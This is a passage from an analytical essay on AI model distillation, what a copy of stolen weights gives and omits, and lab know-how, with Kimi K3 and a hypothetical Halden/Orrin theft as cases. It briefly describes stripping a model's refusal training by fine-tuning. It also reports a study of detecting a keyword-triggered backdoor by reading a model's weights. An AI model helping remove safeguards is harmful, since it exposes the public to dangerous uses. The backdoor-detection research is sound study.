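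If the frontier speeds up, a rival can also be fewer months behind without being any closer in capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), reports that OpenAI's models have been gaining about 14 points a year and Anthropic's about 25. A rival 6 points behind would need about five months to gain those points at OpenAI's pace, but less than three at Anthropic's.

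### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Its 2.8 trillion weights made it the largest open-weight model so far. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages run by the evaluation company Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported this result and noted that earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind.

The headline went too far, because K3's lag depends heavily on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, the same calculation gave 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six when comparing the two countries' long-term trends. These ECI figures use a score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from the first few results available. *On Kimi K3* gave a similar estimate of at least four months and probably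 six. Lambert estimated three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, down from a debated six to nine.

These estimates date from July. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, American labs responded to K3 with rapid releases of their own, so the estimates do not describe the gap at the November 2026 frontier.

K3's preliminary ECI score was also unsurprising, as it lies exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. *On Kimi K3* attributes many of the model's gains to its size. In April, Epoch AI had described the open-weight lag as roughly constant and suggested that this was because the gap in computing power had not changed much either. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, another Chinese lab, thought the overall gap might even be widening.

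The gap may not have narrowed, though part of the dispute is about why it did. If it has stayed about the same since 2025, the remaining question is how labs with far fewer chips kept pace, and distillation could be part of the answer.

### The dispute over causes

The US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters names none of the three and reports no measurements from either side.

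Lambert's view is close to that of the two insiders. He wrote in February that he would not call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training achievements, and in July that it had contributed at most relatively little to K3. He points to changes in K3's design. Moonshot estimates that these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient in its use of computing power as Kimi K2. Moonshot could not have learned how to make the design changes from Claude's replies, which don't reveal how a network's layers are arranged.

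One of the changes, a more efficient way for the model to process long texts, builds on published research from 2024 that other labs had also taken up. Moonshot needed only engineers who could read the papers and make the method work in a very large model, not anyone's secrets. That fits Zander and Kogut's finding about process knowledge that competitors already share. On this account, tacit knowledge does little to protect American labs from Moonshot because Moonshot has much of its own.

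Lambert also thinks that catching up is cheaper than inventing, with or without distillation. An example from biology supports him. Within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a program to do the same, using only general information about AlphaFold 2's design. The team's program scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Knowing that a method works, and roughly what it looks like, can save a rival many failed experiments.

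### Could Fable 5 have taught Kimi K3?

The most specific accusation came in July, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

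Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that the dates made the accusation absurd. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, he wrote, so Moonshot would have had to produce a frontier model in 15 days, which he sarcastically called a world record. Wallstreetcn reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia's count omits Anthropic's first launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. Anthropic disabled the model worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June, and access apparently returned on 1 July. So Moonshot could have used Fable for a few days in June and about two weeks in July.

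That is far too little time to pretrain a model of K3's size, and too little for Fable to have shaped most of its later training. But the K2 Team's entire post-training took 13.3 days, so a final round of training on worked examples from Fable would have been possible. *On Kimi K3* suggests that the distillation in K3 came largely from Fable, which is hard to reconcile with these dates.

Xia's reply also does not address earlier Claude models. Five months before K3 appeared, Anthropic accused Moonshot of 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, which Moonshot could have used to train K3 or its predecessors. The dates are therefore strong evidence against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but very little evidence against distillation from Claude in general.

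### What the volumes can explain

The Chinese labs accused of the most distillation don't have the best models, which suggests that distillation may not be the main reason for Chinese progress. MiniMax allegedly had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot made the stronger model. Before K3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index was GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, which is not among the four labs that Anthropic accused.

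The comparison is rough. Zhipu may have distilled Claude without Anthropic noticing, or distilled another company's model. Labs that were further behind may have distilled more because they needed to. A million well-chosen exchanges could also be more useful than ten million repetitive ones. Even so, volume alone evidently does not determine how good a model becomes, and knowing how to choose and use the text seems to matter a lot.

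Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and recently visited most of the leading Chinese labs, thinks they distil because they lack data. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write training examples, and one team told him that the Chinese suppliers it tried were poor. He thinks this explains why Anthropic had named only independent labs, since a lab inside a large company can use that company's data.

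The accusation against Alibaba fits this explanation poorly. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and its alleged campaign was bigger than the other three combined. Xu conceded that large companies might distil too, though with less need. But if Anthropic is right, even a company with plenty of customer data found Claude's answers worth collecting, perhaps because a model can't learn to write software from shopping records.

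### If access ended

Beren Millidge, whose company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs, thinks that ending Chinese labs' access to American models would not slow them down massively. Like Lambert, he thinks distilled text mainly helps get a model started, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. A lab without a teacher model could have its own model try each problem many times, then train it on the best attempts. This works, but it takes more computing power.

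He says the difficult part is building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, which a lab has to do itself whether or not it distils. A lab could also hire Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American labs hire experts through specialist companies. In his experience, labs prefer a model as a teacher because it is much cheaper.

Millidge's best evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples. But R1-Zero was a very large model, and reinforcement learning alone worked much less well on DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model. A lab with small models and few chips could therefore suffer more than he expects, though it would still have other teacher models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

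Xu also predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs, after which they would find data elsewhere. Nobody has properly tested this prediction. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, but the interruption was short and older Claude models remained available. A proper test would need a long interruption of all the leading American models, and even then the labs would keep the data they had already collected.

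### The ten-fold gap in computing power

Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab come very close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less computing power, but doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold.

The evidence behind this guess is thin, as Epoch admits. Part of it is that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model probably has several times fewer weights. Epoch also uses results from models distilled from R1. On GPQA, they matched models that had needed several times as much pretraining, and on mathematics they matched models that had needed orders of magnitude more. These comparisons measure different things, and none directly measures what a lab like MiniMax saves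 by training on Claude's answers.

If the saving is four-fold, the rival's disadvantage falls from a factor of ten to 2.5, so it still can't match the leader by distillation alone. But these savings multiply, so they should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where a four-fold saving covers about 60% of a ten-fold gap ($\log_{10} 4 \approx 0.6$) and a two-fold saving covers 30%. If Epoch's guess is right, distillation could be the largest single reason poorer labs keep up, as the US official believes, without being enough to close the gap. Lambert and Millidge would presumably expect a smaller saving, but neither gives a number.

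Poorer labs can achieve a lot with relatively little computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, and that K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. Some of that saving comes from improvements in methods that every lab shared over that time. The comparison is also uncertain because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

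A similar guess for R1 and OpenAI's o1, a year earlier, also gives a ten-fold difference. The difference might have grown if distillation had become much more important during 2025, but it did not on these very rough numbers. Distillation may still have contributed a lot at both dates, since OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of taking o1's reasoning to train R1.

### Why benchmark trends can't settle it

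The blogger scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by finding when Chinese labs began to improve unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American labs since about August to October 2025. The blogger puts little trust in this dating and notes that the same pattern could appear because catching up is easier than leading, because the labs trained specifically for the skills the index measures, or because the analysis looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

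More benchmark results wouldn't help much in telling the proposed causes apart, because they would all make scores rise. To separate them, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the text from Claude and once without it, and compare the results. Guha and colleagues ran such experiments on small models. Moonshot or MiniMax could do the same on large ones and may already have done so, but neither has published such a comparison.

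Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Epoch suspects this of open-weight models, and Lambert, who admires Moonshot, suspects it of Chinese ones. When Moonshot introduced K3, it published results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tests concerned vision or agents, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics. Moonshot conceded that K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

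K3 does much worse on some tests that Moonshot left out. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. In an independent British test, its cybersecurity skills were far behind the frontier. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that both weaknesses could be signs of distillation, since a student model learns only what its teacher has demonstrated. *On Kimi K3* discusses a more specific explanation for the cybersecurity weakness, which is that Fable refuses many cybersecurity requests and so produces little for a student to learn from.

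That could explain the cybersecurity result but not the mathematics result, since there is no comparable reason for Fable to refuse mathematics questions. Moonshot's own priorities could equally explain both weaknesses, if it spent most of its reinforcement learning on coding and agents. Any narrow training would probably produce uneven scores, whether or not it involved distillation.

A high score can mislead readers about how much a student model gained by copying. It may overstate how much of the teacher's general ability the student has, and the ability it does have may owe more to the student's developers than to the teacher. Epoch's index also covers only models that someone outside the lab has been able to test. Anthropic's staff began using its stronger Mythos Preview model in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, Epoch could not include the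 model in its index, and rivals could not query it through an account.

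## What possession of the weights gives and what it leaves out

A copy of the weights is the model itself, while a student model trained on another model's answers is at best a close imitation. With the Halden-4 file, Orrin would get every skill that Halden-4 has, without having to work out which prompts bring out the ones worth copying. But the file contains much less of what Halden needs to make Halden-5.

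### What the holder can do at once

If Orrin has enough chips, it can run Halden-4 with its full capabilities from the first day. It also controls the whole computation, so it can see the reasoning text and token probabilities that Halden withholds from its API users.

Halden's safeguards offer little protection at this point. Some are filters that run outside the model, and Orrin can leave them out. Others come from post-training, in which Halden changed the weights so that the model would refuse dangerous requests. Orrin can change them again by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Orrin can also fine-tune it for any other purpose.

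Having the weights also makes Halden-4 a better teacher. An API customer can usually train a student only on written answers, but with the weights Orrin can train the student to match Halden-4's output probabilities or have Halden-4 score the student's own attempts. Orrin can also start the student from Halden-4's weights, so that teacher and student write alike. Xiaomi had this advantage with its specialist teachers.

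A company that downloads a model lawfully has to follow its licence. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). A thief would ignore such terms, but might find it hard to sell the model openly.

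### What is not in the file

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that weights do not reveal the full training text, what the developer filtered out of it or how the developer intervened during training. The weights also don't include the practice tasks and automatic checks used for reinforcement learning, which are separate programs. Earlier versions of the model are missing too, because each training step overwrites the last. Alibaba, for example, released the finished Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights but not the base model it was trained from. Anyone who wants to redo the post-training has to start from a model that Alibaba has already post-trained.

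Most of these things are not tacit. Data, code and logs are files, and Halden protects them by keeping them secret. A thief who can reach the weights might also be able to reach some of these files.

Orrin also needs software that splits the model across many chips and answers thousands of users at once. This is a weak barrier for open-weight models. Willison noted that by 27 July 2026, eleven days after Moonshot announced K3, seven companies were offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter. But Moonshot wanted others to run K3 and described its design publicly. Someone who stole a closed model with an unusual design might have to write this software without any documentation.

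Chips remain a barrier in either case. Even at half a byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes of chip memory, and processing text takes more. Orrin could rent enough chips to use such a model itself, but serving millions of customers or training the model much further would take far more chips.

### The result without the reasons

Interactions between decisions make a recipe hard to reconstruct, but they don't protect a finished model from being copied. A copy of the weights reproduces the combined result of every decision Halden made, including effects that nobody at Halden understands.

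A copy of the weights does not show which training decisions mattered. In the earlier invented example, a lab reached 0.90 only by combining large adjustments with large batches. A rival with the weights gets the 0.90 model without learning that the lab used either option, let alone that each works only with the other. To find out which decisions mattered, the rival would have to retrain the model with one decision changed at a time. Testing 50 decisions this way takes 50 training runs, and testing every pair takes another 1,225. The rival would also need to know the original settings before it could change any of them.

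Halden can't afford 1,275 full-size runs either, so it probably understands only part of why Halden-4 works. But it can build on its list of settings and the results of its smaller experiments.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its language model of that name, describes training choices that someone with only the weights files would have no direct way to discover. The team set the peak learning rate of its 32-billion-parameter model at twice that of its 7-billion-parameter model. The report calls this unintuitive and explains that the larger model's batch size, also twice as large, partly compensates for it. The team also stopped the larger model's pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens, although it had planned the learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion.

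Small decisions in training can also matter. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes one. To save time, Cursor's training software rounded many numbers to a four-bit format. When it used a faster but slightly inexact method of division for this rounding, reinforcement learning broke down after about a hundred steps. The same method did no harm with an eight-bit format. Other labs can avoid the mistake now that Cursor has published it, but they could hardly have learned about it from the finished model.

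Anyone who has the file can see other decisions, such as the number of layers and how they connect, because the model can't run without them. Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, reports that Inkling, an American open-weight model, borrowed its design from DeepSeek-V3. In that design, each token passes through only some of the weights. So having the weights reveals part of the recipe, though DeepSeek had also published this part.

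### Reading a network from its weights

Perhaps a good enough reader could recover more from the weights. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did by reading their weights. It could also write the weights of a working network directly, without training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute that repeated and extended some of this work.

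Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that played simple video games. Both models named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the models did no better than chance, so the information was in the weights.

Most of the information was in the first layer. Each weight in that layer belongs to a known square of the game board and kind of object, and the weights for squares where that object never appears stay at their small starting values. The layer is therefore almost a picture of the board, which a person can also see by plotting the sizes of the weights. To test for deeper understanding, the team trained networks on three less familiar games. Astra recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles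 by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit them.

Astra planned a strategy for playing Breakout and encoded it in the weights of a network, and two models then translated those weights back into ordinary code. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. This result may not carry over to trained networks. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network were not zero, while a trained network of the same design uses nearly all of its weights, and nobody planned what each one should do.

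The test closest to Orrin's problem used two language models with 190 million weights each, one of them trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra had to identify that model by reading the weights, without running any code. When the harmful examples were spread throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 attempts. When they came only at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck, and it didn't find the keyword in either case.

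In the first case, Astra noticed that some very rare tokens had clearly been part of one model's training and not the other's. So weights do keep traces of the training data. But Astra mistook these tokens for the keyword, when they had probably come from the gibberish.

These questions were all easier than the one Orrin would have to answer, because Astra had to say what a network does, or which of two networks is suspicious, not how a lab trained it or why it chose that method. The tests are also small and preliminary, and K3 has over a hundred million times as many weights as the Breakout network. But progress has been fast. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 got 28 of 29 answers right. Better readers of weights, with proper software tools, may one day infer a good deal about a model's training data,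 but they still could not recover an experiment that Halden abandoned if it had no effect on the final weights.

### What firms have built on open weights

Outsiders adapt open-weight models using the weights alone, without the recipe used to train them. Many start from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

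Some companies mainly want a cheap model they control. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbot because the model is "fast and cheap", according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted a Qwen model for document review it had previously done with Claude.

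Cursor went much further. It compared several open models on its own tests, chose Kimi K2.5, and continued pretraining it on a large body of text, mostly code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in an environment built to match the one its customers use. Running these tasks required a system that could start more than 500 virtual computers a second. Cursor released the resulting model, Composer 2, in March 2026. The table shows percentage scores, nearly all of which Cursor obtained with its own testing software.

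| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On CursorBench, the extra training closed 25 of the 28 points separating K2.5 from GPT-5.4, then one of the strongest models available. But Cursor made this test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 to work in the same software, which favours its model. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, is smaller when measured from Moonshot's own score of 73.0 for K2.5.

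Cursor started from the same K2.5 weights again for Composer 2.5, which it released in May. According to *Model Drop*, in the newsletter handyai (2026), Cursor's own training took 85% of the computing used for the model. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used almost six times as much computing as Moonshot had. Having the weights meant that Cursor did not have to work out how to pretrain a very large model, but it still did most of the computing. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

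Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, needed less computing. It adapted Kimi K3 with about 150 chips over two months, according to its *Tenet Research Preview*. It built some 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short request from a law partner, a set of client documents, and an expert's list of points that a good answer must contain. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completed almost twice as many tasks as K3 on Harvey's own benchmark. The gain was nine percentage points, which implies that Tenet still did not fully complete about four fifths of the tasks. Harvey's training partner, Fireworks AI, puts the cost at $5.92 a task, compared with $5.62 for K3.

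Tenet came first on Harvey's contract work benchmark and second on Harvey's main benchmark. On the hard part of a test of professional reasoning, it scored 36.8%, barely above K3's 36.0%. Some of Tenet's reported gains on outside tests may come from the software around the model. K3's score on one corporate law test rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own software without retraining it.

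Thinking Machines, an American lab, took the least from an existing model. It pretrained Inkling itself and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 only to start post-training. When Inkling came out in July 2026, it was the best American open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It scored 148.7 on the ECI, about the same as K2.5, which was almost six months older. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's revised figures, about 14 points higher. Willison quotes Thinking Machines as saying that Inkling is not the strongest model, open or closed.

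None of these companies reached the frontier in general ability, but Cursor and Harvey each came close to it, or passed it on some tests, in a field they knew well. To do so, they had to supply much of what the weights file did not include, such as data, practice tasks and engineering.

These cases have two weaknesses as evidence about stolen weights. First, the open models were already behind the best closed ones when these companies started, by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, whereas a thief with the best model would start level with its developer. Second, Cursor was not a complete outsider. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot says that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Neither company says whether the partnership included technical help.

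### Olmo 3, where the recipe is public

The Allen Institute published almost everything about Olmo 3, including its training data, code, logs and many intermediate versions of the weights. Outsiders can therefore trace part of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from, or go back to an earlier stage and train it differently from there, which a holder of Kimi's weights can't do.

They can also reuse just one part of the recipe. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a different type of language model on Olmo 3's pretraining text and some of its worked examples. Kogut and Zander thought rivals would find this sort of recombination difficult, but having the data makes it much easier. Olmo 3's finished weights would have been little use for this.

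Even a complete recipe leaves work to do. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 56 days training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on up to 1,024 chips, at a cost of about $2.75 million. About nine of those days went on post-training, in which they ran each stage several times with different settings. They explain that post-training has less theory to guide it, so a team has to find the best settings for its base model by experiment. A team that follows the recipe exactly can reuse their settings, but one that changes the base model has to search again, using the recipe as a guide to organising the search.

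The improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, roughly matched Qwen 3 of the same size. It scored 78% against Qwen's 71% on the 2025 AIME, but 58% against 67% on graduate-level science questions. Both models are far behind the frontier today. Publishing a recipe lets others make the same model, but making a better one takes a better recipe or more computing power. Olmo 3 is limited evidence about leading labs because its recipe never produced a frontier model. A leak of Halden's full recipe could help Orrin much more.

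Public recipes make older capabilities cheap to reproduce. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small lab that set out to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from 2024, for $5,090 using chips made for gaming computers.

### How fast a copy ages

A copied model does not get worse at its work, but the frontier moves on. If the frontier rises by $r$ ECI points a year, a frozen copy of the best model falls $g$ points behind after

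$$t = \frac{12\,g}{r}\ \text{months}$$

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a copy falls 8 points behind in about 6.9 months ($12 \times 8/14$). GPT-5 fits this estimate well. It led the index with 150.0 points in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 just under seven months later.

The frontier may now be moving faster. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models improve by 25 points a year, and at that rate a copy falls 8 points behind in 3.8 months. Epoch's figures for early 2026 suggest a similar rate, since it equated the 8-point lag of open-weight models with only four months.

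An 8-point gap matters because the best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly that much. Once a stolen model is 8 points behind the frontier, the thief could download one just as good for free. A copy of GPT-5 stolen on its release day would have kept some advantage over open-weight models for eight months, until Zhipu's GLM-5.1 overtook it. More recently the wait has sometimes been shorter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months on the paper's own set of tests, but that open models took six months to overtake GPT-5.2.

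A copy may keep its advantage longer in some fields. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which is longer than the average lag. A thief interested in hacking would have more time before open-weight models caught up.

Many users don't need the best model. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, when many people considered Fable 5 the most advanced model, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. The economist who analysed the spending concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. A company with an old copy could serve much of this demand for years, though it would have to compete with free models on price.

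Further training can slow a model's ageing in a particular field, as it did for Cursor. Keeping the whole model up to date is harder, and most users of open weights wait for the next release instead. Sequoia Capital warns that if Chinese labs stopped publishing their strongest models, existing products in the West would keep working but fall behind. A thief who can steal every new model can keep replacing the old copy, so ageing protects a lab only if the lab can stop the next theft.

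### Testing the argument for weights

The argument that copying defeats tacit knowledge works only if a model's outputs or weights carry its capability. If "capability" means what a model does, the weights carry it without the reservations that applied to distillation, because a copy has the same skills and gaps as the original.

If "capability" means what a firm can make, weights carry only a small part of it. They give Orrin the model's design, an excellent teacher for distillation and a strong starting point for further training. They don't show Orrin how to pretrain a successor, which of Halden's choices to keep, or which ideas have already failed.

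The argument also requires that the copy keeps its value, or that a rival can improve it, without the maker's know-how. The copy keeps much of its value for a rival that only wants to use the model, but it loses its value within months for one that wants to be ahead. Halden's tacit knowledge still matters because it helps determine how soon Halden-5 arrives.

A company can clearly improve a model in a single field without the maker's know-how. It needs other know-how, but it can buy some of that. Harvey had previously built its product on closed models and had never released an open-weight model of its own. Fireworks AI helped it with the training, and Mercor, which supplies human experts, helped with the data. A newcomer with money and knowledge of its own field can therefore do a lot with copied weights. There is no comparable example of an outsider making a new frontier model from someone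 else's weights.

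## Know-how that stays with researchers and teams

Cursor and Harvey improved other companies' models with know-how they already had or could buy. Making a new frontier model takes more know-how, some of which a rival can get much more easily than the rest. For example, Halden's data mixture is in a file. But Halden's engineers learn from each other how to rescue a failing training run, and no single engineer knows how all the teams fit their work together.

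### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Much of a lab's know-how, such as its data mixture and learning-rate schedule, is codified but secret. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers trade their models' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Chinese labs share ideas more deliberately, and many have close ties to universities and scientific institutes. Lambert builds models himself and is well placed to know, though he gives no examples.

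A secret that a researcher can explain to a friend over dinner isn't tacit, but using it may still take tacit knowledge, which the friend usually has because they are also an expert. A newcomer who heard that Halden doubles the share of code in its training data late in training might not know how late to do it or what else to change.

### Judgement about runs and experiments

Sudden jumps in error like those Halden's engineer faced also happen in practice. Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, describes about 20 such jumps at irregular intervals. Google's engineers went back to a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. This kept the jump from coming back, although the engineers did not fully understand its cause. The same batches did no harm when training started from a different saved copy, so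 the data alone was not responsible.

Google published the fix, so that know-how is now codified, but an engineer still has to judge whether a new irregularity is the same problem, a sign of a faulty chip, or harmless.

Choosing which small experiments to trust takes similar judgement. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, including the transformer, the network design behind most language models, save proportionally more computing power as models grow. A small test would undervalue such a method. Other methods work in a small model but fail in a large one, where failure costs far more. Epoch suspects that labs with the largest training runs therefore tend to stick to methods they already trust.

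Researchers also have to decide which test results matter. Lambert thinks the leading American labs have a better sense of this than outsiders, who rely on public benchmarks that are easier to tune a model for. When presenting the Olmo models, he has argued against averaging results, because an average can hide one result that is very different from the others. A newcomer can easily learn that advice and still not know which odd result to worry about.

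These accounts show that model builders rely on judgement, but not how they acquired it. They probably learned much of it by working with more experienced colleagues, as the laser builders did, but they could also have learned it alone from enough failed runs.

### Teams that depend on one another

Some problems take more than one team to solve. To find a fault like the inexact rounding that broke Cursor's reinforcement learning, people who write software for the chips and people who study the model's behaviour have to share what they find.

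Pretraining and post-training also affect each other. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares two Meta models on tasks the company had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. When both models scored the same on the targeted tasks, the newer one did better on the others. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, though it does not report a test that changes only the base. If Meta is right, a post-training team can't tell how good its methods are without knowing what base model the pretraining team will give it.

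Teams can codify tacit knowledge about coordination. In 2022 Meta reported that hardware failures had contributed to at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training OPT-175B on 992 chips. In 2024 it reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, but only three interruptions in that period needed significant manual work. Meta's engineers had turned much of what they knew about recovering from failures into software, which is the kind of codification Kogut and Zander described. The software let Meta train on far more chips, and it would also help anyone who stole the code.

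### What labs spend on finding out what works

If a rival could learn all this from the leaders, it should need few experiments of its own. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which had disclosed their spending on computing power for research and development when they went public. The last column of the table is calculated from the proportions in the third.

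| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The cost of the final runs is an estimate based on the number of calculations each released model needed and the rental price of chips. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, generating training text, and models that the companies never released.

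Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Zhipu does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's final training, the share falls to about 12%, though this underestimates the share because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

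So copying does not seem to have spared either lab most of its exploratory work. But the spending doesn't show that the resulting knowledge is tacit. Most experiments are recorded in log files, so Orrin could save a great deal of money by stealing Halden's logs. If Orrin had obtained OpenAI's complete recipe from 2024 and repeated only the final runs, it would have spent about a tenth as much on computing as OpenAI did.

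### Pay, poaching and lawsuits

Labs also pay researchers high salaries. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch estimates that the American salaries are around twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for the cost of living.

High pay is only weak evidence of tacit knowledge. Junior researchers arrive without the lab's secrets or habits, so the lab must be paying them mainly for ability. It may also pay experienced researchers for their practised judgement, for what they remember of a former employer's secrets, and to take them away from a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributes.

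Epoch mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral, a French lab with much less computing power. But researchers also leave universities and smaller companies for the largest labs, so poaching spreads know-how without necessarily helping the labs that are behind.

Elon Musk's company xAI filed the best-known lawsuits over such moves. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for running data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the case against OpenAI, mainly because the complaint described conduct by former xAI employees rather than by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file an amended version.

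Suits like these protect codified knowledge best, because a court can examine a copied file. A lab can hardly sue over an engineer's improved sense of when to stop a training run. California, where many of the labs are based, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Halden can therefore ask a court to order its former engineer to return the files, but it usually can't stop the engineer from using general skills at Orrin.

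### How much difference a lab's own methods make

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate a developer's own methods from its computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

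$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing and $c$ is the number of calculations used in training. The term $\delta_t$ depends on when the model came out and stands for progress that all developers share. The term $\nu_j$ depends on which company made the model, and is the "secret sauce". Whatever is left over for the individual model goes into $\varepsilon$.

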